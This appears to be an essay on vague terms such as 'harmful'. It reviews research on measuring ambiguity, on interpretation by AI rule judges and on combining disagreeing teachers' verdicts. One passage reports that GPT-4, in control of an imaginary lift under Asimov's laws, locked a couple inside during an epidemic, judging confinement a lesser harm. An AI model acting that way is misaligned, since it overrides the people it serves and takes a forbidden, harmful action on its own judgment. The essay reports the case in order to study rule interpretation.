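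Pollock asks whether lack of control is a problem only for externalists. Levari and colleagues' third study suggests that it isn't. The students were trying only to keep their own use of "blue" steady for 800 dots, not to change the English language, yet they drifted, even with money at stake for some of them. A teacher who sincerely tries to keep using "harmful" in the same way may drift too, so a learner would have to ask her again about some of the earliest cases to find out whether she has.

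## Does clarification make people and language models agree in practice?

To test whether clarification brings people closer together, we need to measure how sure they are as well as how many take each side. A group can split six to four when everyone is sure or when everyone hesitates. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called DELTA that distinguishes these two cases.

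### Indecision and disagreement

Dong and colleagues designed DELTA for written policies. They describe a case and ask each rater two questions: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? To adapt this to the clerk, we can ask each rater whether a 60-hour week is harmful, and then whether it is harmless. Let x be 1 for a rater who answers "yes" and then "no", 0 for one who answers "no" and then "yes", and 0.5 for one who gives the same answer to both. If p is the average of x over all the raters, the disagreement score for the case is

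4p(1 − p).

The reasoning is that if we draw two raters at random and ask each for a verdict, the verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). This is never more than one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1. The score is also the sum of two parts:

4p(1 − p) = 4 × (the average of x(1 − x)) + 4 × (the variance of x).

The first part measures indecision. It is zero for a rater with a definite verdict and largest for one whose x is 0.5. The second part measures how much the raters differ.

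| Ten raters on a 60-hour week | p | From indecision | From differences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six say "harmful", four say "not harmful" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Five say "harmful", three say "not harmful", two are undecided | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| All ten are undecided | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

This only partly solves the problem raised at the beginning, that a hundred people with private limits and a hundred people who waver can produce the same response curve. Suppose every rater is completely undecided but answers each question by tossing a mental coin. About half will give the same answer twice and count as undecided, while the rest will happen to sound definite. The score is still close to 1, but only half of it now comes from indecision. If the raters remember their first answer and make the second consistent with it, none of it does. The first part of the score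 therefore detects hesitation only in people whose answers show it.

An x of 0.5 can reflect a gap in the policy as well as a rater's hesitation. Dong and colleagues give the example of a policy that students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on course material. The policy neither prohibits nor explicitly permits this, so a rater may answer "no" twice without finding any word in the policy vague. Dong and colleagues use "ambiguity" for everything the score picks up, which includes vagueness, ambiguity in the narrower sense, and cases the policy doesn't address.

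The score for a whole policy is the average over its cases, so it depends on which cases the researchers choose. If a group of raters produced the same response curve as the wavering teacher, which rises in a straight line from 40 to 72 hours, "harmful" would score 0.17 averaged over every week from 1 to 128 hours. It would score 0.69 averaged over only the weeks from 41 to 71 hours. Dong and colleagues therefore say that scores are comparable only between policies that the same raters have judged on the same cases.

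### Human raters and simulated ones

Hiring people to judge every policy on every case is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built a version of DELTA that runs on language models. One model generates raters with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist. A second model writes a short paragraph about each rater's values and then answers the two questions as that rater would.

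To test this, they wrote 20 policies on speech about harm or violence at universities. The policies ranged from platitudes about a "welcoming environment" to rules as precise as the legal test for incitement. They took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty people in the United States, split evenly among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each policy on all 20 cases. The researchers then ranked the policies twice, once by how much the human raters disagreed and once by how much the simulated raters did.

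The rank correlation between the two was 0.48, which Dong and colleagues call moderate (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). With only 20 policies, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the evidence is thin. It also comes from a single subject. Asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was, or how much people would disagree about it, worked much less well.

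The last result matters to anyone who plans to ask a model which words in a rule need clarifying. In a second test, Dong and colleagues created ten policies that should produce agreement and ten that should produce conflict, using a scenario based on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. The simulated raters separated the two groups perfectly, while a model that rated the policies directly ranked them in nearly the reverse order. But they designed the test to expose this weakness in direct rating, and they do not claim that their own method would pass a test designed against it.

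We would most like to predict disputes that arise outside studies. Dong and colleagues cite work by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal on prediction markets, where people bet on whether something will happen and may later argue about whether it did. Language models scored the contracts for clarity. If we picked one contract that people later disputed and one that they did not, the disputed one would have the lower score about three times in four.

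Each of these figures measures agreement at only one point in time, so they show where clarification might be needed but not whether it would work.

### Does vague wording win wider support?

Dong and colleagues expected to find that vague wording wins support because people can interpret it differently, but they did not. Such an effect would occur if, for example, a committee that couldn't agree on a maximum working week still agreed to forbid "harmful" ones because each member read the word in their own way. It would give people a reason not to clarify vague wording.

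They used four public discussions on Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. One was about ride-hailing apps in Taiwan, and three were about climate policy in Austria. In each, Polis had sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote differently. The researchers measured a statement's cross-group support as the share of agreement in whichever group agreed with it less. Statements with higher DELTA scores did not receive significantly more cross-group support in any of the discussions.

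Further evidence comes from an experiment with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements which a divided group might accept. In groups that started out divided, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed, so ambiguous wording seemed to weaken support without winning over opponents.

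Dong and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous statement may fail to reassure either side about what it would mean in practice. Their data cannot show this, since ambiguous statements may differ from clear ones in other ways, such as length. The DELTA scores also came from simulated raters, and nobody checked them against human ratings on these topics. Members of the public voting on a website are in a different position from committee members who must sign a document by a deadline, so vague wording may still help the committee.

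### Telling the judges how to read a rule

Many developers now train language models with written rules, and often use a model to decide whether a reply complies. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example about the word "harm". GPT-4 was given control of an imaginary lift and told to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside, even when told that eight hours had passed. It had written that imprisoning them could also count as harm, but a lesser one.

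To measure how often such judgments diverge, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the list that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. They asked five openly available models whether replies in real conversations, from a collection called WildChat, complied with each rule. They measured disagreement by *entropy*. If a share p of the judges says that a reply complies, this is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

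It is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. It rises and falls with 4p(1 − p), which is 0, 0.64 and 0.96 for the same splits.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then tested the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations, with and without an instruction on how to interpret the rule. They adapted twelve instructions from principles that American courts use to interpret statutes. For example, one instruction is to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, and another is to follow the rule's purpose.

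| What the reply must do | Entropy with no instruction | With the best of the twelve | With the worst of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
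| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Most instructions helped, but a lot of disagreement remained. Even 0.40 is more than half of what a four-to-one split in every conversation would produce. The best instruction varied from rule to rule. Telling the judges to treat a rule's omissions as deliberate worked best for the rules about equality and human control, and worst for the one about assumptions. Someone who had to choose an instruction in advance would therefore see more disagreement than the third column suggests.

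An instruction can also create disagreement. For the rule about humanity's benefit, He and colleagues compared the average drop in entropy where the judges had disagreed with the average rise where they had been unanimous. The drop was larger than the rise for only one of the twelve instructions.

This experiment measures agreement between models, not whether an instruction leads to correct verdicts. The judges agreed more when told to read the rule about humanity's benefit narrowly than they had without an instruction (0.61 against 0.76), and they also agreed more when told to read it broadly (0.68). But narrow and broad readings of a rule sometimes lead to opposite verdicts on the same reply. If there is a correct verdict in such a case, at least one of the readings leads to the wrong one.

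### Rewriting the rule

He and colleagues also tried changing the rule instead of the judges. They had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge each reply twelve times, once under each instruction. A smaller model rewrote the rule to make the twelve verdicts agree. In one version, they gave the smaller model examples of hard cases, had it propose revisions, and kept the best. In another, they trained it with a reward for agreement and a smaller reward for staying close to the original wording. They then tested the revised rules on the same 5,000 conversations, none of which they had used for the rewriting.

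| Original rule, shortened | Revised rule, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
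| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These reductions are large. The entropy would be 0.413 if one of the twelve verdicts differed from the other eleven in every conversation, and 0.033 if this happened in about one conversation in twelve.

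But the revisions may not have made the vague words any clearer. The first three replace a duty to do something with a duty not to do its opposite. When a user asks for a cake recipe and gets one, it is hard to say whether the reply "opposes cruelty", but it plainly doesn't condone any. If many of the conversations were like this, the revision mostly settled how to judge replies that have nothing to do with cruelty. A reply that describes a humiliating practical joke would be as hard to judge as before, but such replies are rare, so they would barely affect the average.

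The revisions may also change what a rule requires. He and colleagues acknowledge that requiring opposition to torture is different from forbidding approval of it. They asked seven people whether each revision had substantially changed the meaning, counting "mostly preserved" as 1, "unsure" as 0 and "significantly changed" as −1. The new rule about torture averaged 0.43, so most but not all of the seven accepted it.

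Without a reward for staying close to the original rule, some revisions lost its meaning altogether. One turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". This revision's average score was −0.86. Judges can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but, as with the 48-hour rule, their agreement doesn't answer the original question. He and colleagues warn that consistent verdicts may not match what a rule's writer intended.

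The convergence in this experiment is also closer to stability than to agreement between parties, because it consists of one model's verdict no longer depending on how we tell it to read the rule. A model can be stable in this way even when other models disagree with it. Of all 56 rules, the one about equality and fair treatment produced the least disagreement when Qwen2.5-32B judged it under different instructions (entropy of at most 0.03), but the most when the five models judged it without such instructions (0.81).

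### When models apply the same principles

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar problem when starting from human choices. Developers often train models on records of which of two replies people preferred. These records don't include people's reasons, so some researchers have a language model propose a list of principles, called a *constitution*, that would explain the choices. Clifford and colleagues argue that such a list is not yet a rule for making decisions, because it doesn't specify what to do when the principles conflict.

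The same list of principles can give opposite verdicts on the clerk's week, depending on how the principles are combined. Suppose a learner infers three principles from a teacher's verdicts: a week is harmful if it leaves too little time for sleep, if the worker did not consent to it, or if it pays too little to live on. The clerk has too little time for sleep but consented to the week and is well paid. If each principle counts as one vote, the week is harmless by two votes to one. If the principle about sleep takes priority, the week is harmful.

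Clifford and colleagues compared such procedures on three collections of preferences, using six language models. In one procedure, a model read the whole list of principles and chose a reply. In another, a model applied each principle separately and the majority decided. The two procedures led to the same choice 73.4 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. With only two replies to choose from, they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, so this result is about midway between chance and perfect agreement.

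Dong and colleagues accurately cite the 73 per cent as the rate at which different "executors" of the same constitution agree, but these executors are two procedures for combining principles, not two different models. Clifford and colleagues tested agreement between models separately, by giving pairs of models the same single principle and the same two replies. When both models judged that the principle applied, they agreed on which reply it favoured 72.2 per cent of the time.

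Much of this disagreement arises because each model is inconsistent in its own judgements. When the same model judged the same pair again, it agreed with itself only 80.5 per cent of the time. So about 20 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement between two models would remain even if the second were a copy of the first. In DELTA's terms, most of the disagreement is indecision, and a learner built on such a model would not even have reached stability.

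Clifford and colleagues also tried to make the principles clearer. They discarded the poor ones early and had a model rewrite the doubtful ones using examples where those principles had failed. One original principle favoured the reply that "uses more specific and professional language". The new principles were longer and often included exceptions, such as preferring concrete details except when the user has asked for brevity.

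| | Original principles | Clearer principles |
|---|---|---|
| Model reading the whole list agrees with majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Two models agree on which reply a principle favours | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| Two models agree on whether a principle applies | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Model reading the whole list matches people's choices | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote matches people's choices | 60.7% | 64.6% |

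The clearer principles brought the two procedures closer together, though the margins of error overlap. They barely improved agreement between models, and models agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied, perhaps because each exception also has to be interpreted. The gain was much smaller than the one He and colleagues obtained by rewriting rules for a single judge. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that wording that settles a question for one model may not settle it for another.

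The last two rows report what Clifford and colleagues call accuracy. In our terms they also measure agreement, because the standard is what people happened to choose. Lists with little in common can meet that standard almost equally well. On one collection of preferences, two models produced lists that matched people's choices 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of the time. One list emphasised understanding the user's concerns and relationships, while the other included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. A learner could predict its teacher's choices equally well from either list and still not know what she cared about.

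### Why models might agree

The models in these studies are older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026, and stronger models may well agree more, as Clifford and colleagues' results suggest. The weakest of their six models, GPT-5.4-nano, agreed with the others only 65 to 67 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed 80 per cent of the time, about as often as a model agrees with itself.

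Such agreement is weaker evidence of a correct reading when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five judges each misread a rule in one case out of five. If their mistakes are independent, all five misread the same case only about three times in 10,000, so a unanimous verdict is very strong evidence. But if all five have learned the same misreading from similar training text, they are unanimously wrong in one case out of five. Entropy can't distinguish these shared mistakes from correct unanimous verdicts, because it is zero for both.

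Language models are probably somewhere in between. The five judges in He and colleagues' panel came from only three developers (two Qwen models, two Gemma models and one Llama). When a narrow and a broad reading of a rule led to different verdicts, all five tended on average to give the broad one without being told to. We can't tell from the verdicts alone whether this is because the broad reading is usually right or because the models picked up a preference for it in training, from people who write about rules or people who rate chatbots' replies.

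People can share biases too, but it is easier to find people with different backgrounds than a capable language model that did not learn from much the same text. This makes comparing models with people a useful check. By the two measures above, they matched only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.48 for disagreement about campus speech and about 65 per cent agreement on choices between replies.

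### Context and deliberation

In the studies described so far, the judges worked separately. In an older study with people, the Judgment Sieve (2023), Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang measured how unsure each person was about a case and, separately, how far people with different perspectives diverged. They added context where people were unsure and had people deliberate where they diverged. Dong and colleagues, who describe the study as a source for their own distinction between indecision and disagreement, report that this reduced both, while giving every case the same treatment tended to improve one and worsen the other.

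The finding makes sense for the clerk. Raters who hesitate over a 57-hour week because they don't know whether he works nights need that information, and discussing the case with others who also lack it would not help. Two raters who know everything about his week and still give opposite verdicts don't need more facts about it, but hearing each other's reasons may change their minds.

Adding context and deliberating both have limits as remedies. If context removes someone's uncertainty, the case was not borderline for her. Dong and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski, in which people judged whether one sentence followed from another. On many items, disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more judgments, and extra context did not remove it. Vagueness or ambiguity may explain the disagreement in those cases. Deliberation can produce agreement because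 someone offers a good reason or because someone gets tired of arguing, and a measure of agreement does not distinguish between the two.

### Who moved?

Dong et al., He et al. and Clifford et al. all compare verdicts that raters or models gave without talking to each other. The Habermas Machine experiment comes closer to a clarifying exchange, since people and a model went through more than one round. But the participants rated how much they agreed with a statement rather than applying a disputed word to a series of cases.

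To see whether an exchange settles "harmful" between a person and a model, we would need each one's verdicts before and after it. Suppose a nurse counts the clerk's working weeks as harmful from 52 hours and a model from 62, so they disagree about the ten weeks of 52 to 61 hours. After discussing the clerk, both draw the line at 58, and the disagreement score for those ten weeks falls from 1 to 0. The score would have fallen by the same amount if the model had adopted the nurse's line, or the nurse the model's. If we want models to learn from people, these are very different results, and we can distinguish them only by looking at each one's verdicts separately.

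A second test a month later would show whether the agreement was stable. It should include weeks and workers the two never discussed, because they might have agreed about the clerk without agreeing about anyone else. We would also need a comparison group of pairs who talked about something else in between, since people change some of their verdicts over time anyway. Even if both parties were still at 58 hours a month later and agreed about fishermen too, this would show only that they agreed and that their agreement was stable, not that they were correct.

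## What should a learner do when its teachers disagree?

A learner that asks several people about the clerk will probably get different answers. Suppose a union organiser calls a week harmful if it is longer than 45 hours, the company doctor if it is longer than 56, and the manager if it is longer than 68. They agree about weeks of up to 45 hours and weeks of 69 or more, but disagree about the 23 whole-hour lengths in between. Taking a vote makes sense only for some kinds of disagreement.

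### Facts, lines and concepts

The teachers may disagree because they believe different things about the clerk. If the manager thinks the clerk can sleep through quiet night shifts, and there are no quiet night shifts, the learner can tell the manager that there are none and ask again.

They may also accept the same facts but set different thresholds for harm. The organiser and the doctor might both understand harm as an added risk of serious illness and trust the same table of risks, but he might object to a risk of 1 in 2,000 while she objects only when it reaches 1 in 400. More medical research won't resolve this disagreement.

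Teachers may also disagree because they use one word for different concepts. Perhaps the organiser calls a week harmful when it leaves the clerk no time for his family, and the doctor calls it harmful when it makes him ill. The learner can detect this by asking for comparisons. People who share a concept and differ only in where they draw the line should agree about which of two weeks is more harmful. But the organiser would call 60 hours of light desk work more harmful than 40 hours of breathing solvent fumes, and the doctor would say the opposite.

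People can keep arguing over a word even after they notice that they use it differently. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gives art, democracy and social justice as examples. Each side insists that its own use is the proper one, and Gallie thinks such disputes can be reasonable even though no argument will end them.

Gallie's model is an imaginary championship with no points or judges, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. The game is something like skittles, and one team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Each team's supporters call it the champions, even when a rival has more supporters. According to Gallie, they are all arguing about the same championship if every team developed its style by imitating the same *exemplar*, an earlier team or tradition whose way of playing they all accept as right. The exemplar's play combined speed,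 direction and spin, and its admirers can reasonably disagree about which mattered most.

On Gallie's account, an essentially contested concept applies to a valued achievement that has several parts and may change with circumstances. People can rank the parts differently, and they know that others contest their use of the concept. A word that muddles two different concepts could also meet these conditions, so Gallie adds that the users must all accept an exemplar and that their rivalry must plausibly help develop what the exemplar achieved. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, treats the exemplar as the key to the theory, though other interpreters play it down. If a word's reference depends on an exemplar, rivals can disagree about the same subject even when their criteria have little in common.

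"Harmful" fits only in part, and "a decent job" would fit better. Harm has several components that people weigh differently, and new kinds of work keep raising new questions about it. But harm is not an achievement, and it is hard to name an original example that everyone who uses the word is trying to follow.

Gallie also calls such concepts "persistently vague", because a person's proper use of one today does not reliably predict her proper use of it tomorrow. So even a complete record of the organiser's verdicts on clerks might not show what he would say about delivery riders. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, applies the idea to arguments about "competence" and "professionalism" in medical education, and reads Gallie as denying that sharper definitions or better data would end them.

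### Arguing about a word by using it

When teachers who know all the facts keep disagreeing about whether a week is harmful, they may be arguing about how to use the word. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this *metalinguistic negotiation*. Their first example comes from the linguist Chris Barker. At a party where everyone can see how tall the physicist Richard Feynman is, a newcomer asks what counts as tall around here, and someone answers, "Feynman is tall." The newcomer learns something about the local standard but nothing about Feynman's height. If another guest objects that Feynman isn't tall, the two disagree about how people there use the word.

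In another example, Oscar and Callie taste the same chili, and he says it's spicy while she says it isn't. On Plunkett and Sundell's analysis, both may be saying something true, because each has a different threshold in mind. They still disagree about whether they should use "spicy" in a way that covers this chili. A survey of speakers could settle the dispute about Feynman but not this one.

People can disagree even when they mean different things by a word, which weakens arguments like Moral Twin Earth that infer shared meaning from disagreement. Plunkett and Sundell add in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* that this point holds even if nobody has conclusively proved their analysis.

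If the company has a rule against harmful working weeks, the organiser and the manager have good reason to negotiate over what counts as "harmful". When the organiser calls a 60-hour week harmful, he may be proposing that the rule should cover it. A learner that treats his remark as evidence of what "harmful" means would then be mistaking a proposal for a report of how the word is used. Asking him which he meant may not help, because Plunkett and Sundell think people often don't realise they are negotiating about a word.

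The learner can ask the teachers to avoid the word "harmful" for a while and describe the effects instead, such as "makes him ill" or "leaves him no time for his family". If they then agree about everything, they disagreed only about the word. If they still disagree about whether the company should allow 60-hour weeks, that was probably the real question, and the learner will get more from their reasons than from their verdicts.

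Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. They might not be sufficient because two managers could argue over whether to head a column on a form "harmful" or "hazardous" without disagreeing about how to treat anyone.

In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast accepts that some value disputes are metalinguistic. But Plunkett and Sundell say that people negotiate a word's best use on the basis of its existing social role, and Rast thinks this gets the justification backwards. The organiser would probably side with Rast, since he wants 60-hour weeks banned because they are harmful, not counted as harmful because the company bans whatever it calls harmful.

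### Combining the three lines

Suppose the learner has shared the facts and sorted out the concepts, and the three lines are still at 45, 56 and 68 hours. It could combine them in several ways:

| Rule | Harmful | Not harmful | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 57 hours or more | up to 56 | none |
| Require unanimity | 69 hours or more | up to 45 | 46 to 68 |
| Follow the strictest teacher | 46 hours or more | up to 45 | none |

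The majority line is the middle of the three, so it is harder to manipulate than their average. If the organiser exaggerates by giving his line as 20 hours, the average falls from about 56 hours to 48, but the majority line stays at 56.

If there is an external standard, a majority is a good guide to it only when the teachers are right more often than not and make different mistakes. If each of three teachers is right about a given week 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35 per cent of the time, less often than any one of them. If one teacher can detect the standard better than the others, the learner may do better to follow her instead of the majority. The doctor is a natural candidate because she knows most about illness, but that knowledge does not make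 her an expert on how much illness is acceptable.

If no external standard exists, the majority can't be right or wrong, and the case for voting is that it gives each teacher an equal say. The learner then needs a reason for asking these three people rather than, for example, three clerks.

Voting can also give conflicting answers when teachers give reasons. Suppose all three agree that a week is harmful if and only if it is both exhausting and unwanted. The organiser thinks the clerk's week is both. The doctor thinks it is exhausting but he wanted it, and the manager thinks it is unwanted but not exhausting. A majority finds the week exhausting and a majority finds it unwanted, so by the shared definition it is harmful, yet only one of the three calls it harmful. Legal theorists call this the *doctrinal paradox*. The learner has to decide whether to count verdicts or reasons, since either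 would count as following the majority.

The unanimity rule adapts supervaluationism by treating each teacher's line as an acceptable way of making "harmful" precise. The learner asserts only what is true on every teacher's line. It calls 69 hours harmful and 45 hours harmless, and makes neither claim about 57. It can still assert that if 57 hours are harmful then so are 58, because this holds wherever the line falls. It can also assert that there is a longest harmless week, although it can't say which week that is.

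To use this rule, the learner has to assume that every teacher is competent and that nothing favours one competent teacher's line over another's, but it doesn't have to assume an external standard. The competence assumption matters because a single eccentric who objects to anything over ten hours would leave every week from 11 to 68 hours unsettled.

Asking more people also makes the rule less informative. If people's limits are normally distributed around 56 hours with a standard deviation of 5, the shortest and longest limits will on average be about 8.5 hours apart with three teachers, 25 with a hundred and 32 with a thousand. The majority line, by contrast, becomes more stable with more people. The learner could require only 90 per cent agreement, which would leave about 13 hours open, but it would need a reason to choose that figure. Whichever figure it chooses, the open range will have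 exact ends, and most speakers don't think the word is that precise.

A learner can follow the strictest teacher without assuming that he is right about harm, provided that a harmful roster is much worse than an unnecessarily short one. A clerk who needs the overtime might dispute that condition.

### Three theories of vagueness and three kinds of feedback

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who design AI systems take on assumptions like these unreflectively. They match three theories of vagueness with the kinds of feedback that designers and their critics favour:

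| Theory | What fixes the boundary | Favoured feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | A fact, which more information may help to reveal | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Nothing, because the world gives no objective basis for preferring one definition | Refusal: rejecting a system as unsuitable |
| Semantic indeterminism | A community's agreement, as far as it goes | Checking that outcomes are fair to different groups |

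Dobbe and colleagues find each approach incomplete. Designers can't learn preferences where there is little behaviour to observe, or where observing it would amount to surveillance. People who refuse a bad system have not yet said what a good one would be like. Those who check for fairness still have to choose among many definitions of it. Dobbe and colleagues propose combining these kinds of feedback and adding *dissent*, meaning objections unlike any the designers have heard before, which challenge the terms everyone had agreed on. A learner that only combines the lines its teachers draw cannot record the organiser's complaint that nobody asked the clerk.

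The matches are looser than they appear in the table. Williamson's epistemicism gives little support to preference learning, since he doubts that we could ever work out the boundary from what people say and do. Dobbe and colleagues also connect epistemicism with the claim that one of any two options must be better unless they are equal. This doesn't follow, because an epistemicist holds that "A is better than B" is either true or false. The claims that A is better, that B is better, and that they are equal could all be false.

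The philosopher Ruth Chang, on whose work Dobbe and colleagues draw, thinks this really happens. She calls two options *on a par* if we can compare them but neither is better and they are not equal. Suppose the clerk can work 45 hours at times the manager sets or 58 hours at times of his own choosing, and neither seems better for him. If they were equal, an extra £1 a week for the shorter roster would make it better than the longer one, but it doesn't seem to.

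The rosters may be impossible to compare, or "better" may be vague, so that one roster is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the other. One argument against the first explanation is that working 90 hours at times he sets himself would clearly be worse than the 45-hour roster. If we shorten that long week one hour at a time until it reaches 58, it is hard to believe that removing any single hour makes the two impossible to compare. But this is a sorites argument, so we shouldn't rely on it heavily.

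If two options are equal, the learner can toss a coin. If they are on a par, "it may matter very much which you choose", as Chang writes in a passage quoted by Dobbe and colleagues, so the learner has good reason to leave the choice to the clerk. Chang developed the idea of parity for a single person choosing, and Dobbe and colleagues extend it to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power. But disagreement is not itself a sign of parity. The organiser may be certain that 45 hours are better and the manager that 58 are, and one of them may be right.

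### The case for leaving the word open

However the learner combines its teachers' judgments, its users may never find out that the teachers disagreed. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) worry about what people lose when a language model settles such questions for them. They define *ambiguity collapse* as a model picking one of a word's several legitimate readings, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle its meaning. They count vagueness as a form of ambiguity, and "harmful" is one of their examples.

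They sort the risks into three levels. At the level of *process*, people get less practice weighing different readings, and authority over the word passes to the companies that build and deploy the model. At the level of *output*, the user sees one answer and may not realise that there were others or that choosing between them took a value judgment. At the level of the *ecosystem*, the effects of many answers accumulate. One reading may become the default everywhere, or models may give different groups different readings, so that people talk past each other.

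In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that a law prohibited because they depicted "sex acts". Gur-Arieh and colleagues regard the Bible as a classic borderline case. If the model answers only "yes" or "no" about it, the librarian doesn't learn that the answer is debatable.

Another example is an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom consulted a language model about the word's ordinary meaning. The model's answer was that the installation could count, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. Its answer read as if it were a fact about English rather than a choice between readings. A judge who makes such a choice would ordinarily justify it in public, and the losing side could appeal.

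Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one reading to be useful, and that people and institutions routinely do the same. They think models differ from people and institutions because so many people consult them, their answers sound final, and there is usually no procedure for challenging those answers. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave it to others to measure how often the harm occurs.

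Gur-Arieh and colleagues also criticise He and colleagues, who tried to reduce disagreement between model judges, for treating this disagreement as noise when it may reflect readings that reasonable people could hold. Some of it probably is noise, since Clifford and colleagues found that a model often disagrees even with itself. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues would still worry if the judges all agreed, because it would then be easier to overlook that someone had chosen a reading.

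### Is vagueness itself useful?

Leaving a word open can be useful even if the benefit doesn't come from its vagueness. In *What Is the Value of Vagueness?*, Lanius (2021) rejects nine arguments for the value of vagueness. For each one, he asks whether the benefit comes from borderline cases and the lack of a sharp boundary, or from some other feature of the word. For example, "many people died" and "more than 1,000 people died" are both easier to remember than "324,542 people died", even though the second phrase is precise. They are easier to remember because they are *general*, meaning they are true in many different situations.

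Others argue that vague words save us from having to measure. Lanius answers that a precise word would require measuring only in cases near its boundary, where measuring would at least give us an answer. Under a 48-hour limit, for example, nobody has to check a timesheet to know that about 30 hours is allowed.

Lanius gives a similar reply to van Deemter's claim that vague words help people search. In van Deemter's example, one of an emperor's 1,000 eunuchs has stolen a diamond, and the only witness says that the thief was tall. The emperor saves time by searching the eunuchs from the tallest down. According to Lanius, this works because "tall" comes in degrees, and a word can come in degrees and still have a sharp cut-off.

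The only use of vagueness that passes his test is to manipulate people with a slippery slope argument built on a sorites series. A manager who wants a 72-hour week, for example, could ask employees each month to add one hour to their week, and each time ask what difference an hour could make.

Most of the benefits that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe don't depend on vagueness either. Because the slogan "we are the 99%" was general and left out details, it united people who were angry about debt, housing or wages. A possible exception is the evidence they cite from the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin that drivers may slow down and have fewer accidents on streets with fewer markings and signs. The uncertainty itself seems to help there, because it makes drivers pay attention. But a vague word in a rule may not have the same effect.

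A company can postpone a decision without using a vague word. Its policy can allow work weeks of up to 45 hours, forbid those of more than 68, and leave the rest to a panel. Everyone then knows which cases the panel will decide, though not how it will decide them.

### The case for settling it

People still have to act on a word whose meaning is unsettled. If a law forbids harmful working weeks without defining "harmful", an inspector must still decide whether to fine an employer. Lanius notes that legal scholars have widely regarded vagueness as a threat to the rule of law, and Dobbe and colleagues warn of arbitrary trade-offs where there are no agreed standards.

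Suppose equal numbers of inspectors draw the line at 45, 56 and 68 hours, and the authority assigns them at random. An employer with a 50-hour week then has a one-in-three chance of a fine, and one with a 60-hour week has a two-in-three chance. In one out of nine such pairs, the employer with the 50-hour week is fined and the one with the 60-hour week is not. Employers cannot plan around this, and an inspector can favour a friend without clearly misusing the word.

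Gallie's defence of contested concepts also has limits. He thinks rivalry is worthwhile if it improves what the rivals care about, but he allows that it might hinder that improvement instead. Even successful rivalry could do too much harm, for instance if the players neglected their proper business or their supporters split into savage political camps.

The case for leaving "harmful" open is strongest when the teachers weigh different considerations, can still learn from one another, and have time to talk before they must act. It is weaker when people need to know in advance what will get them fined, or when whoever applies the word has power over the others and isn't accountable to anyone. There is little reason to leave the word open in clear cases, since someone who asks whether drinking bleach is harmful needs a direct answer.

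The parties can often agree on a rule without agreeing on what "harmful" means. The company could cap the working week at 56 hours for a year, record why the organiser and the manager objected, and let clerks appeal. A learner should then store the company's limit separately from what each teacher thinks is harmful. If it records only that 57 hours are harmful, it may apply the compromise to a nurse at another company, where nobody agreed to it.
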